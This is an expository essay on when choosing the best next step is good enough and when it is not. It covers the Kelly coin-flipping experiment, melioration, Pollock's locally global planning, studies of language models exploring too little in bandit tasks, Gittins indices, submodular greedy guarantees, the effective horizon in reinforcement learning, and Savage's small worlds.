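Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players, truthfully, that it had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side at even odds, and they kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250. Players learned about this cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at financial firms.

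Only 21% of the players finished at or near the maximum payout, 28% lost practically everything, and the average payout was $91. Two thirds bet on tails at some point, although heads was always more likely. Eighteen people bet their whole balance on a single flip. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who bet a fixed share of their balance on heads every time, between 10% and 20%, had a 95% chance of reaching the maximum.

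Maximising expected value one flip at a time is only sometimes to blame when a player bets the whole balance. Suppose there is no cap and the player cares only about the expected amount of money. Betting a fraction f of the balance on heads multiplies the expected balance by 1 + 0.2f, so betting everything is best on every flip, however many are left. After 300 flips the expected balance is about 10²⁵ dollars, but the player has only about a 3 in 10⁶⁷ chance of winning every flip and otherwise ends up with nothing. Few people would want to play this way, but they would need a different utility function to avoid it, because planning ahead wouldn't change the answer.

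One alternative is the logarithm of the balance, which makes every doubling equally valuable. The player should then choose f to maximise

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f)

The best f is 0.2. This follows from the Kelly criterion, under which a player in a game at even odds bets a fraction 2p − 1 of their balance, where p is the probability of winning. The best f is again the same for one flip as for 300, because the logarithm of the final balance is a sum with one term for each flip. Without a cap, a player who followed this rule for 300 flips would finish with about $3.2 million on average, but the median would be only about $10,500.

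With a cap of $250, the number of flips matters a great deal, even to someone who cares only about expected money. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* works out the best policy by calculating backwards from the last flip. For a player with $25, it gives these results:

| Flips left | A best opening bet | Expected final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $30.00 |
| 3 | $25 | $43.20 |
| 10 | $14 | $62.60 |
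| 50 | $6 | $138.80 |
| 100 | $4 | $191.30 |
| 150 | $3 | $219.70 |

With three flips left, a player with $25 can reach at most $200, so the $250 cap makes no difference and betting everything is best. With many flips left, a cautious player will probably reach the cap anyway, while a player who goes bust can't use the remaining flips. The best policy for 300 flips is worth $246.61 on average. Betting the whole $25 on the first flip is worth at most $150, because the bet fails 40% of the time and winnings are capped at $250.

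Suppose a greedy player knew the cap and always maximised their expected balance after the next flip. They would bet everything with $25, $50 or $100, but only $50 with $200, since winning more would be pointless. They would reach $250 about 19% of the time and otherwise lose everything, for an average of about $48. The real players averaged nearly twice as much, despite their mistakes.

*Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that the horizon can matter even without a cap. Suppose the player also has $25,000 in savings, and their utility is the logarithm of their total wealth. If there is only one flip, they should bet the whole $25, because losing it would hardly affect them. With 25 flips, the best opening bet is about 66% of the balance, because the $25 could grow into an amount that matters to them, but only if they keep some money to bet with. Viswanathan concludes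 that betting everything can be rational for someone with other money, though the example supports doing so near the end of the half hour better than at the beginning.

The coin game is evidence against applying expected utility theory to one flip at a time, not against the theory itself, though some people have taken examples like these as evidence against the theory. The online essay *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory* argues that the theory suits only choices that people repeat many times. A commenter replied that greedy maximisation does fail in the coin game, but that a player who uses the theory to plan the whole game reaches the maximum over 94% of the time.

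The planning is also manageable here. Viswanathan's 25 flips can produce over 33 million sequences, but the best bet depends only on how many heads there have been so far, which leaves 325 situations to consider. Even so, according to Haghani and Dewey, the simple rule of always betting 10% to 20% on heads and stopping at the cap is worth just under $240, or about 97% of the optimum. This rule needs no planning. The Kelly criterion, which suggests the 20%, did come from maximising expected growth, but only five of the players had heard of it, and knowing about it didn't seem to help two of them.

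### Better pay now, less pay overall

In the coin game, a greedy player takes too much risk. Even without risk, people can lose by picking whichever option currently has the higher yield and ignoring how that choice changes future yields. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and colleagues studied this behaviour, which they called melioration.

In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) describe someone who can eat free hamburgers or free caviar. The person's enjoyment of hamburgers never changes, but they enjoy caviar less the more of it they have eaten recently. A meliorator eats caviar until it is no more enjoyable than a hamburger, and so loses the extra pleasure it gave. A maximiser stops sooner, while caviar is still more enjoyable.

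They also describe an earlier experiment in which people earned two cents each time they pressed one of two keys, then had to wait before pressing again. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often key 1 had been pressed in the last ten presses.

Suppose someone who always presses key 2 waits 8 seconds each time, and each use of key 1 adds 0.6 seconds to each of the next ten waits. Pressing key 1 saves 2 seconds now but adds a total of 6 seconds to later waits. Someone who always presses key 1 therefore waits 12 seconds each time, and in ten minutes earns $1.00 instead of $1.50.

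In the real experiment, too, always pressing key 1 earned about 67% as much as always pressing key 2. None of the 17 participants found the best strategy. All but one used key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% used key 1 at least 90% of the time. But they had not been told how the waits worked, and they could not learn key 2's value from a single try, as they could with the untried option in the bandit problem. A person who occasionally tried key 2 would have found only that it was slower, because its benefit appears gradually over the next ten presses.

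The later experiments gave more mixed results. In one, 64 people chose between two coin dispensers whose payments depended on the person's last 6 or 20 choices. Herrnstein and colleagues scored them on a scale where 1 meant the best possible mix of choices and 0 meant the mix that melioration predicts. The average was 0.81 when the last 6 choices counted and 0.67 when the last 20 did, and people improved with practice. A second experiment, in which each dispenser paid less the more often a person chose it, produced more melioration. When the last 20 choices counted, people who had not yet played another version averaged 0.27.

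This suggests that people often ignore delayed effects because they have trouble noticing them. With a longer window, each choice affects more later payments and changes each one less, so its delayed effect matters just as much but is harder to notice. Ignorance is probably not the whole explanation, because people still tended to meliorate, though less strongly, after Herrnstein and colleagues explained how to maximise earnings. Temptation may also play a part, as it does for someone who knows they work too much but finds it hard to stop.

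Animals show the same tendency more strongly. In typical experiments, rats and pigeons approximately meliorated and so lost between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. But when choices have no important effects on later payoffs, melioration and maximisation predict the same behaviour, so an economist could observe many such choices without learning which of the two describes that behaviour.

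Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, emphasise that people's choices over time can be predictably suboptimal by their own preferences, so the criticism doesn't depend on an economist's opinion of what people should want. Expected utility, or total utility when there is no risk, measures what people lose, but a person at a keyboard can't use it to discover that the last ten presses matter.

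### Acts that make sense only as parts of plans

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that classical decision theory is wrong to evaluate acts one at a time. In one example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. The truck can hold both, but the load might damage its springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 10, delivering the silver is worth 6, each trip subtracts 1, and the risk of damage subtracts 4 on average. Taking only the gold is worth 9, taking only the silver is worth 5, and taking both together is worth 11. An agent that compares these three acts will overload the truck, although two separate trips would be worth 14.

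The example is a good objection to using the theory greedily. It is a weaker objection to applying expected utility to policies, because a policy of making two trips scores higher than one of overloading the truck. Pollock accepts that agents should evaluate plans, but thinks that choosing the best plan raises a new problem.

Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 5, to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging is worth 3. The plan "office 1" beats "office 2" by 5 to 4. But "office 2, then recharge" is worth 7, which beats "office 1", and "office 1, then recharge" is worth 8. Adding another useful errand to the office 2 plan would put it ahead again. As long as there are more useful errands to add, every plan loses to some longer plan, so none is optimal.

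A realistic agent can't avoid this problem by comparing only complete plans, which specify what the agent will do in every situation for the rest of its existence. Pollock finds it plausible that such plans have comparable expected values, but no realistic agent could construct one. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

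Pollock therefore suggests comparing changes to what the agent already intends to do. The agent's master plan combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. If M is the master plan and C is a possible change to it, the marginal expected value of C is

EV(M with change C) − EV(M)

where EV means expected value. It is rational to make the change if this number is positive. The robot's errands no longer cause trouble, because if it already intends to recharge, recharging counts equally for both offices. Pollock calls this approach "locally global planning", since the agent works on small plans but judges them by their effect on the whole.

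Planning never has to end. Pollock's agent acts on the best master plan it has found so far and keeps looking for improvements when it has time. This resembles Simon's satisficing, except that Pollock's agent replaces a good enough plan when it finds a better one.

Pollock also gives an example in which people do well without considering every situation. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100, and each press costs $2. On average, half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The player has 300 chances to press a button and can pay $1 between presses to look at the table.

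By Pollock's count, a planner could face more than 10⁷⁴⁴ different states of knowledge in this problem. Yet people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. The first press of a button is worth $53 on average. If it fails, the block must be greasy, so another press is worth only $8. Pollock found that none of the available planning programs could solve the problem, though even a greedy rule would have worked without a complete plan.

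Locally global planning also climbs step by step, like Elster's natural selection, because the agent adopts only changes that improve the master plan. But the agent evaluates each change by all of its later effects, so it can still decide to save money or wait for a better offer. It may instead get stuck when an improvement requires several changes at once. For example, if it already plans to overload the truck, deciding to take only the gold would lower the master plan's value from 11 to 9. To improve the plan, it has to replace the single trip with two trips in one change. Pollock allows such combined changes, but the agent still has to think of them. He suggests some ways it might do so, but acknowledges that the theory is not ready to be programmed.

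Defenders of optimisation have replied that an agent can choose the best of its salient options, meaning those it has in mind. This also avoids a search through all possible plans, and it keeps the rule of maximising expected utility. It is slightly more demanding than Pollock's principle, which permits any improvement. A robot that knew of two cheaper petrol stations would have to choose the better one, whereas Pollock's principle would let it switch to either.

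The disagreement seems fairly small in practice. Pollock also says the better of two additions is the one that adds more value, and both sides agree a rational agent need not find the best of all possible plans. Neither view specifies which options the agent should consider, so an agent that considers only bad ones could satisfy either view and still do poorly.

### Do language models explore enough?

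Researchers have recently used bandit problems to test whether language models look beyond the next payoff. The model reads a description of the options and a record of its past choices and rewards, then picks again. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 model at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

With ten options and fifty rounds, the two larger models tried only about 65% of the options even when they wrote out their reasoning first, and the smallest tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. They did nearly all their exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept returning to the best option they had found. The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its record, even if it paid badly, but the largest mostly avoided this.

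Schmied and colleagues next asked the largest model to use upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm for bandit problems. UCB scores each option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average payoff so far. The bonus is larger for options that the agent has rarely tried. The model correctly identified the option with the highest score 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried.

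The models were much better at using information than at collecting it. When Schmied and colleagues made them try every option once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, increased the share of options the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for trying new options during training raised that share further, from about 50% to 70%.

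These models were fairly small, and greedy choice looks better in short games like these than it would in longer ones. With twenty options and fifty rounds, the larger models had less regret than UCB, which spends its first twenty rounds trying each option once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of rounds. As in the two-option example, exploration needs enough later rounds to make up for the reward lost while exploring.

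Making a model's choices more random is a poor substitute for exploration. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models two options, which paid off either 25% of the time each or 75% and 25% of the time. The models explored too little in both cases. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, mainly changed how the behaviour looked and could cause badly formatted answers. When both options pay off equally often, though, an agent loses nothing by always picking the same one, so the rigid behaviour in that case is mainly a warning about other problems.

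*DORA Explorer* (2026) proposes a way to improve exploration without retraining the model, by shifting gradually from exploring early on to using the best option. It also measures how often an agent never picks the best option in the second half of a game. This is useful because an agent that usually finds the best option quickly, but sometimes settles on a bad one for good, may still have a respectable average reward.

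More reasoning helps with some things more than others. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates collecting evidence from using it. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round, and then has to identify the biased one. The presses themselves earn nothing. The best possible player succeeds in about 68% of games, and people averaged about 61%, roughly the same as the best models.

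Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misreading the evidence by about 11 percentage points, but it reduced their losses from choosing the wrong buttons by only 3. Several models matched or beat people at interpreting evidence. All of them were worse than people at collecting it, though in one case the difference could be due to chance.

The best strategy in this game is the greedy one of pressing whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the biased one. Without extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose buttons almost independently of what it had seen, so greed alone doesn't explain its poor choices. A model can therefore collect evidence badly by sticking too closely to its current favourite, as in Schmied and colleagues' experiments, or by giving it too little weight.

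What a model has learned from text can also affect how much it explores. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave the options names that suggested how good they were. Models then explored less, which improved their results when the names were accurate and made them much worse when the names were misleading. Under expected utility theory, relying on an informative name is reasonable because the name is evidence about the payoff. But an agent that stops exploring because of a name may never find out that the name is wrong.

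Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected total. The extra exploration could still make sense for an agent that had reason to expect positive rewards, because a loss would then suggest that something better was available. Austin and colleagues suggest that models get this expectation from their training text, where positive rewards are common.

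## When is the best next step good enough?

In some problems a greedy rule is the best strategy. Pressing the most likely button was optimal in Guiomar and colleagues' game, and a player with logarithmic utility in the uncapped coin game should bet the same fraction whether one flip remains or 300. Researchers have found several conditions under which an agent can ignore the future and lose little or nothing. Most of their proofs compare the greedy rule with the policy that has the highest expected payoff over the whole period, so the researchers still have to consider the long run even if the agent doesn't.

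### A score that already includes the future

An agent can sometimes choose greedily without loss if it scores its options by the right quantity. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example with sealed boxes. An agent can open any number of boxes, at a cost of 1 each, but may keep only one prize. It has already found a prize of 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

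If the agent opens one more box and then stops, it gains an average of 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1 from box 1 and 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 from box 2. A greedy rule therefore opens box 1 first, then box 2 if box 1 is empty, for an expected total of 11.3. Opening the boxes in the opposite order yields 11.4.

The economist Martin Weitzman found a score that gives the right order for opening the boxes. A closed box's score is the prize the agent would need to have already for opening the box to be barely worthwhile. Box 1 has a score of 12, since 1/2 × (14 − 12) equals the cost of 1, and box 2 has a score of 13. The best policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest score until the agent has a prize at least as large as every remaining score.

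John Gittins applied the same idea to a much larger class of problems, including many bandit problems. An option's Gittins index is the sure payoff per round that would make the agent indifferent between trying the option and taking the sure payoff forever. With probability 0.4, the option in the earlier example pays 1 in every round; otherwise it pays 0 in every round. If the game never ends and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

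Suppose the sure alternative pays g in every round, for a total of 10g. If the agent tries the uncertain option first, it has a 0.4 chance of earning 10. Otherwise it earns nothing in the first round and then switches to the alternative, which is worth 9g from the second round on. The agent is indifferent when

10g = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9g

so g = 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. The agent should therefore give up a sure 0.85 per round to try an option that will probably pay nothing, and whose expected payoff in the next round is only 0.4. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states the general rule for choices like this one: experiment if the index is higher than the sure payoff, and avoid the option if it is lower.

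The index depends heavily on how much the agent cares about later rounds:

| Discount factor | Gittins index |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a discount factor of 0, only the next round matters, and the index is the same as the immediate expected payoff.

When an agent has several uncertain options, the best policy is to always choose the one with the highest index. This theorem requires that the agent uses one option at a time, that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, and that an option does not change while the agent uses another. The agent must also know the probabilities that govern each option. Finally, either the agent discounts later rewards and all rewards stay within fixed limits, or every option would eventually end if the agent kept choosing it, with a finite expected total of gains and losses.

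The house seller's problem does not meet these conditions, because a refused buyer does not come back. The ten-round bandit game does not meet them either, because each round spent on one option leaves fewer rounds for the others.

The index saves a great deal of computation. If ten options can each be in 100 states, a planner who considers them all together faces 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. To find the indices, the planner can instead solve ten separate problems with 100 states each. Peter Whittle recalled a well-known colleague saying that the bandit problem was not the sort of problem that could be solved.

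In some applications the index is very simple. If a computer has several jobs of known length and the aim is to minimise their average finishing time, the job with the highest index is the one with the least work remaining. Jobs of 1, 2 and 6 minutes then finish after 1, 3 and 9 minutes, an average of 4.3 minutes. Doing the longest first would raise the average to 7.7. Someone can follow the shortest-first rule without knowing anything about expected utility.

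But in the bandit problem, the agent can't define the index without a long-run objective. Each index is the solution to a small planning problem, and the agent is greedy only in how it compares the solutions. Here expected utility supplied the algorithm as well as the standard for judging it. The optimality theorem fails, however, if the contents of different boxes are correlated, or if the agent can take a box without opening it first. Scully and Terenin still recommend the index in many of these cases, because it often performs well even when it isn't optimal.

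### Actions that teach the agent equally

An agent can choose using only the expected payoff of its next action if it would learn the same thing whatever it did. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a game with two buttons and 30 presses. The right button pays 1 with probability s, and the left button pays 1 with probability 1 − s. The player doesn't know s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

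In this game, a win on one button is the same evidence as a loss on the other. Suppose two presses so far have favoured the right button and one has favoured the left. The player should then estimate that the right button pays 60% of the time and the left 40%. Whichever button they press next, there is a 60% chance that the result will favour the right button, which would raise the estimate for that button to 67%, and a 40% chance that it will favour the left, which would lower the estimate for the right button to 50%.

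The player's later prospects are therefore the same either way, and only the immediate payoff differs. The proof works backwards from the last press, where the player should pick the button more likely to pay because no presses follow. On the press before it, the choice doesn't affect the expected value of the last press, so the player should again pick the button more likely to pay now. The same argument applies to every earlier press.

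Ostwald and colleagues show that no possible policy has a higher expected total reward than the greedy rule, even if it uses the whole history in complicated ways. Expected utility theory is the standard for judging the rule, but the player only has to keep count of the evidence for each button. In an experiment, 60 participants chose the better button on 81% of presses, starting at chance and reaching about 85% by the tenth press.

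A small change to the game would invalidate the proof. If the left button always paid 50% of the time and the player knew this, they could learn only by pressing the right button, so it might again be worth trying even if it looked slightly worse.

### Diminishing returns

Even when a greedy rule isn't optimal, it may be guaranteed to come fairly close. Suppose a health service can open clinics at two of three sites. The northern site would serve ten villages and the southern site ten others. The central site would serve six of the northern villages and five of the southern ones, or eleven in all. A greedy planner picks the central site first and then the southern site, which adds five villages, for a total of 16. The northern and southern sites together would have served all 20, so the greedy planner achieves 80% of the optimum.

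The planner can't do much worse than this because the clinics have diminishing returns: the more sites are already open, the fewer new villages another one can add. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. A function f that gives a value to every set of choices is submodular if

f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

whenever T contains everything in S and x is not in T. In other words, x adds at least as much to a smaller set as to a larger one that includes it.

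George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy planner who makes k choices achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible value. They assumed that f is submodular, that an extra choice never lowers the value, and that making no choices is worth 0. The guarantee is 75% for two choices and about 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

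To see why, suppose the best k sites would serve 100 villages, and the greedy planner's sites so far serve 40. Opening all of the best k sites as well would add at least 60 villages. Since returns diminish, at least one of those sites would add 60/k or more by itself. The greedy planner picks the site that adds the most, so each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum.

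The planner doesn't have to know which sites are best, but the 63% guarantee is meaningless without a definition of "best". Looking further ahead can help in particular cases, as it would with the three clinics, but in general it can't raise the guarantee without a lot more computation. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction above 1 − 1/e in every problem of this kind.

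The guarantee for Camara's greedy investor was lower, at one half. The investor has to take one option from each menu in a fixed order, whereas the health service can start with whichever site is best.

For some problems, a greedy rule finds the exact optimum. Suppose an engineer wants to connect several towns with the most valuable set of links that contains no loops. Repeatedly adding the most valuable link that doesn't complete a loop always produces the best network. Scully and Terenin describe an extension, due to Sahil Singla, in which the engineer must pay to find out how valuable each link is. The rule is still optimal if the engineer ranks the links by their Gittins indices. In problems where a greedy rule of this type guarantees only a fraction of the optimum, the version with indices guarantees the same fraction. Scully and Terenin therefore suggest that the index is a good way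 to define "greedy" under uncertainty.

None of these guarantees applies when choices are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Half a bridge is worth nothing, so a planner who looks only at what the next step adds may never start building.

### Environments that make exploration unnecessary

A greedy learner can lose a lot because it stops trying options that look bad. In some environments this does little harm, because there are plenty of other good options or because the learner gets the information anyway.

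Suppose a greedy learner has a 50% chance of giving up on any good option after a few unlucky results. With only one good option, it misses out half the time. With ten, if its luck with each is independent, it gives up on all of them less than once in a thousand games. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati et al., 2020) shows that in several problems of this kind, the greedy rule's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In one of them, average payoffs are spread evenly over a range and there are many more options than the square root of the number of rounds, so a game of 10,000 rounds would need well over 100 options.

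With a huge number of options, the learner could spend the whole game trying each one once. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) instead have the learner pick a sample of the options and act greedily within it. They prove that this method's worst-case regret is close to the best possible in several problems with many or infinitely many options. They recommend greedy rules for many practical problems, and find that the rules' theoretical disadvantage is smaller when the game is shorter.

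*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives a general answer to when greedy learning succeeds. The algorithm starts with the set of possible combinations of average payoffs. After collecting some initial data, it repeatedly finds the combination that best fits the results so far and picks the option with the highest average payoff in that combination.

Suppose option A pays 0.5 on average and option B pays 0.7, but the learner can't rule out that B pays only 0.3. A few bad results from B could make the lower figure fit better. The learner then picks A, and because A pays 0.5 as expected, it never has a reason to return to B. Slivkins and colleagues call a misleading possibility like B paying 0.3 a decoy. Now suppose the learner knows that the two averages add up to 1.2. The longer it stays with A, the more certain it becomes that A pays 0.5. It can then work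 out that B pays 0.7, and switch.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, the greedy rule succeeds if and only if there are no decoys, meaning that learning an inferior option's exact reward is always enough to show that it is inferior. Without decoys, the rule's expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. If there is a decoy, then for some initial data the learner has a positive chance of choosing the wrong option forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also prove a partial version of the result for infinitely many possibilities.

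The chance of getting stuck may be very small. If it is 1%, and the wrong option loses 0.2 per round, the expected loss after 1,000 rounds is only about 2. A designer might reasonably accept this, since exploration has drawbacks too. A website that tests an unpromising product on one customer mainly benefits later customers, and it may be unable to get anyone to try the product. Slivkins and colleagues point out that shoppers who read all the reviews and buy whatever looks best are already collectively following a greedy rule.

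Varied circumstances can remove the decoys. Suppose a shop recommends a wine from one of its suppliers each day, but doesn't know how much its customers' enjoyment depends on sweetness and how much on strength. If each supplier's wines vary in both qualities, independently of the other suppliers' wines, the shop will end up recommending many combinations of sweetness and strength whatever it currently believes, and can then work out how much each quality matters. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule succeeds in a simplified model of this kind, even if the variation is slight, although earlier guarantees for such problems weaken as the variation shrinks.

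The variety has to include everything that matters. If only one supplier sells organic wine, and the shop wrongly believes that customers dislike it, the shop may never recommend the wine and so never discover the mistake.

The greedy rule rarely succeeds when circumstances don't change. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard bandit problems, including one where similar options have similar payoffs. They also show that when there are no decoys, any reasonable algorithm succeeds if it avoids options that its data show with high confidence to be inferior. The greedy rule therefore succeeds in those cases mostly because the problem is easy.

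Slivkins and colleagues measure success by expected regret, but their learner doesn't need the prior probabilities that Savage's theory would require. So they evaluate the learner by its expected payoff without assuming that it is an expected utility maximiser in the full sense.

### The effective horizon

Many reinforcement learning algorithms that train neural networks explore largely by acting at random, yet they often learn games quickly. In theory, random exploration could be hopeless. If a game lasts 50 steps with three possible actions at each, and only one sequence of actions wins, there are about 7 × 10²³ sequences to search.

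Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to explain why. They built complete tables of the states, actions and rewards in 155 game environments without randomness. Most were short versions of video games, and some had tens of millions of states. From the tables they calculated the best possible policy for each environment and the average reward an agent would get if it took a given action and then acted at random until the end.

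In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always took the action with the highest such average would play optimally. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, or 77%. It did so in only 15 of the other 51, or 29%.

Random play can be a good guide to the best next move. Suppose a game has ten moves with two choices each, and the player earns a point for every correct move but receives the points only at the end. At the first move, a player who considers only the next reward sees no difference between the choices. But a correct first move followed by random play earns 5.5 points on average, and a wrong one earns 4.5. A few dozen random games for each choice would usually show which is better.

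In other environments the agent has to look a few steps ahead before random play becomes informative. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, plays m random games after each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. It then does the same for the next step. If there are A actions to choose from and the game lasts T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps in total, which equals T² × A^H if

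H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It depends on both how far the agent has to look ahead and how many random games it needs to tell actions apart.

If only one sequence of actions wins, the correct first move has the highest average under random play, but the agent would have to play an enormous number of random games to notice. The effective horizon is then about as long as the game. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Freeway has three actions, so the algorithm would need at most about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for a game of that length. PPO and another common algorithm, DQN, each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

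Across the environments that PPO solved, the learning time predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual learning time, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier theoretical prediction. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.58. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed within five million steps. It predicted one algorithm's learning time about as well as the other algorithm's actual learning time did.

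This is strong evidence that many standard test environments require little planning. But a designer can't easily use the effective horizon to check a new environment, because calculating it requires a complete table. Nobody had derived from the theory that random play would be such a good guide, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the optimal policies, which maximise total reward over the whole game, to find this out.

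In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reran the test in the same environments, but with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. An agent guided only by the averages from random play could still get at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the environments.

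Laidlaw and colleagues also built a learning algorithm, SQIRL, which trains a neural network to predict the results of random play and then looks at most a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of the environments that both DQN and PPO solved, and none of those where both failed. This supports the idea that the algorithms succeed for similar reasons. The comparison somewhat favors SQIRL, because they tuned how far it looked ahead and how much data it collected separately for each environment.

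### Random play as a guide to reasoning

In one important class of problems, choosing the step with the highest value under random play is provably optimal. In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider a language model that writes the answer to a maths problem one token, or piece of text, at a time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the answer is correct. A token's value under random play is the probability that continuing at random from it leads to a correct answer. This probability is positive exactly when at least one continuation is correct, so if a correct answer exists, a model that always picks the token with the highest value stays on a path to one.

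In a small example, the model writes three letters, each A, B, C or D, and only four of the 64 possible sequences are correct. If it begins with A, choosing the other two letters at random gives a 1 in 16 chance of a correct sequence. The correct second letter raises this chance to 1 in 4, and the correct third letter makes success certain. Any wrong letter reduces the chance to zero.

The proof doesn't show how to find these probabilities. Random tokens almost never form a correct proof, so estimating the values from random text would be hopeless. He and colleagues start from a model that already writes sensible text and train it to estimate the values. Their method also chooses among promising tokens at random, so that the model keeps finding different solutions. On three sets of competition problems, it improved the rate of correct first answers by 8.2 points over existing methods.

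The guarantee depends on every success being equally good. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, describe a mountain race where the guarantee fails. A runner can take a path over a ridge or a slower one through a forest. Both paths fork. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain victory and the other into a chasm. In the forest, either branch gives a 75% chance of winning.

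If the runner will choose at random at the next fork, the ridge gives a 50% chance of winning and the forest 75%, so a runner guided by these values takes the forest path. But a runner who will choose correctly at the next fork should take the ridge, which then guarantees a win.

Looking one step further ahead solves the problem, because the runner can see that the better branch on the ridge is worth 100%. Retraining can have the same effect. Karwowski and Douglas study models that learn from their own choices instead of from random ones. Once such a model learns to take the better branch at the fork, its estimate for the ridge rises, and it becomes more likely to choose the ridge at the start.

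## Does fuller optimisation pay when probabilities must be estimated?

Looking one step further ahead helped the runner in the mountain race because the map gave the right odds for every path. Agents usually have to estimate such odds from limited data, and errors in those estimates may mislead an agent more when it optimises more thoroughly. In some problems, a crude rule does better than a careful calculation even if the calculation takes no time or effort.

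### Small worlds

Savage was cautious about where his own theory applied. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten:

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, extra washing-up | Five-egg omelette, extra washing-up |
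| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage called a problem like this a small world. The cook can list every relevant state and outcome, so a probability and a few utilities are enough to determine the best choice. Savage thought it ridiculous to treat a whole life this way, by listing every possible future and choosing one policy for all of them. He said people could not even plan a picnic like this. They have to isolate a small world from the larger one, and he knew of no general rule for doing so.

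In *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz bases a wider criticism on this step. He considers someone deciding how to spend a free Saturday. Before calculating the expected utility of a day at the beach, the person has to decide which options to consider, how much of the rest of their life is relevant, and how to compare a swim with a visit to a friend on one scale. Schwartz calls this framing and argues that rational choice theory can't provide a method for it. In a casino, the rules of the game already determine the framing, and Schwartz thinks theorists mistake this special case for the normal one.

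Schwartz is right that the formula can't frame a problem, as Savage had already conceded, but this doesn't imply that people should use some other standard once they have framed it. Schwartz recommends "intelligent reflection" instead, but admits that no rules distinguish good reflection from bad.

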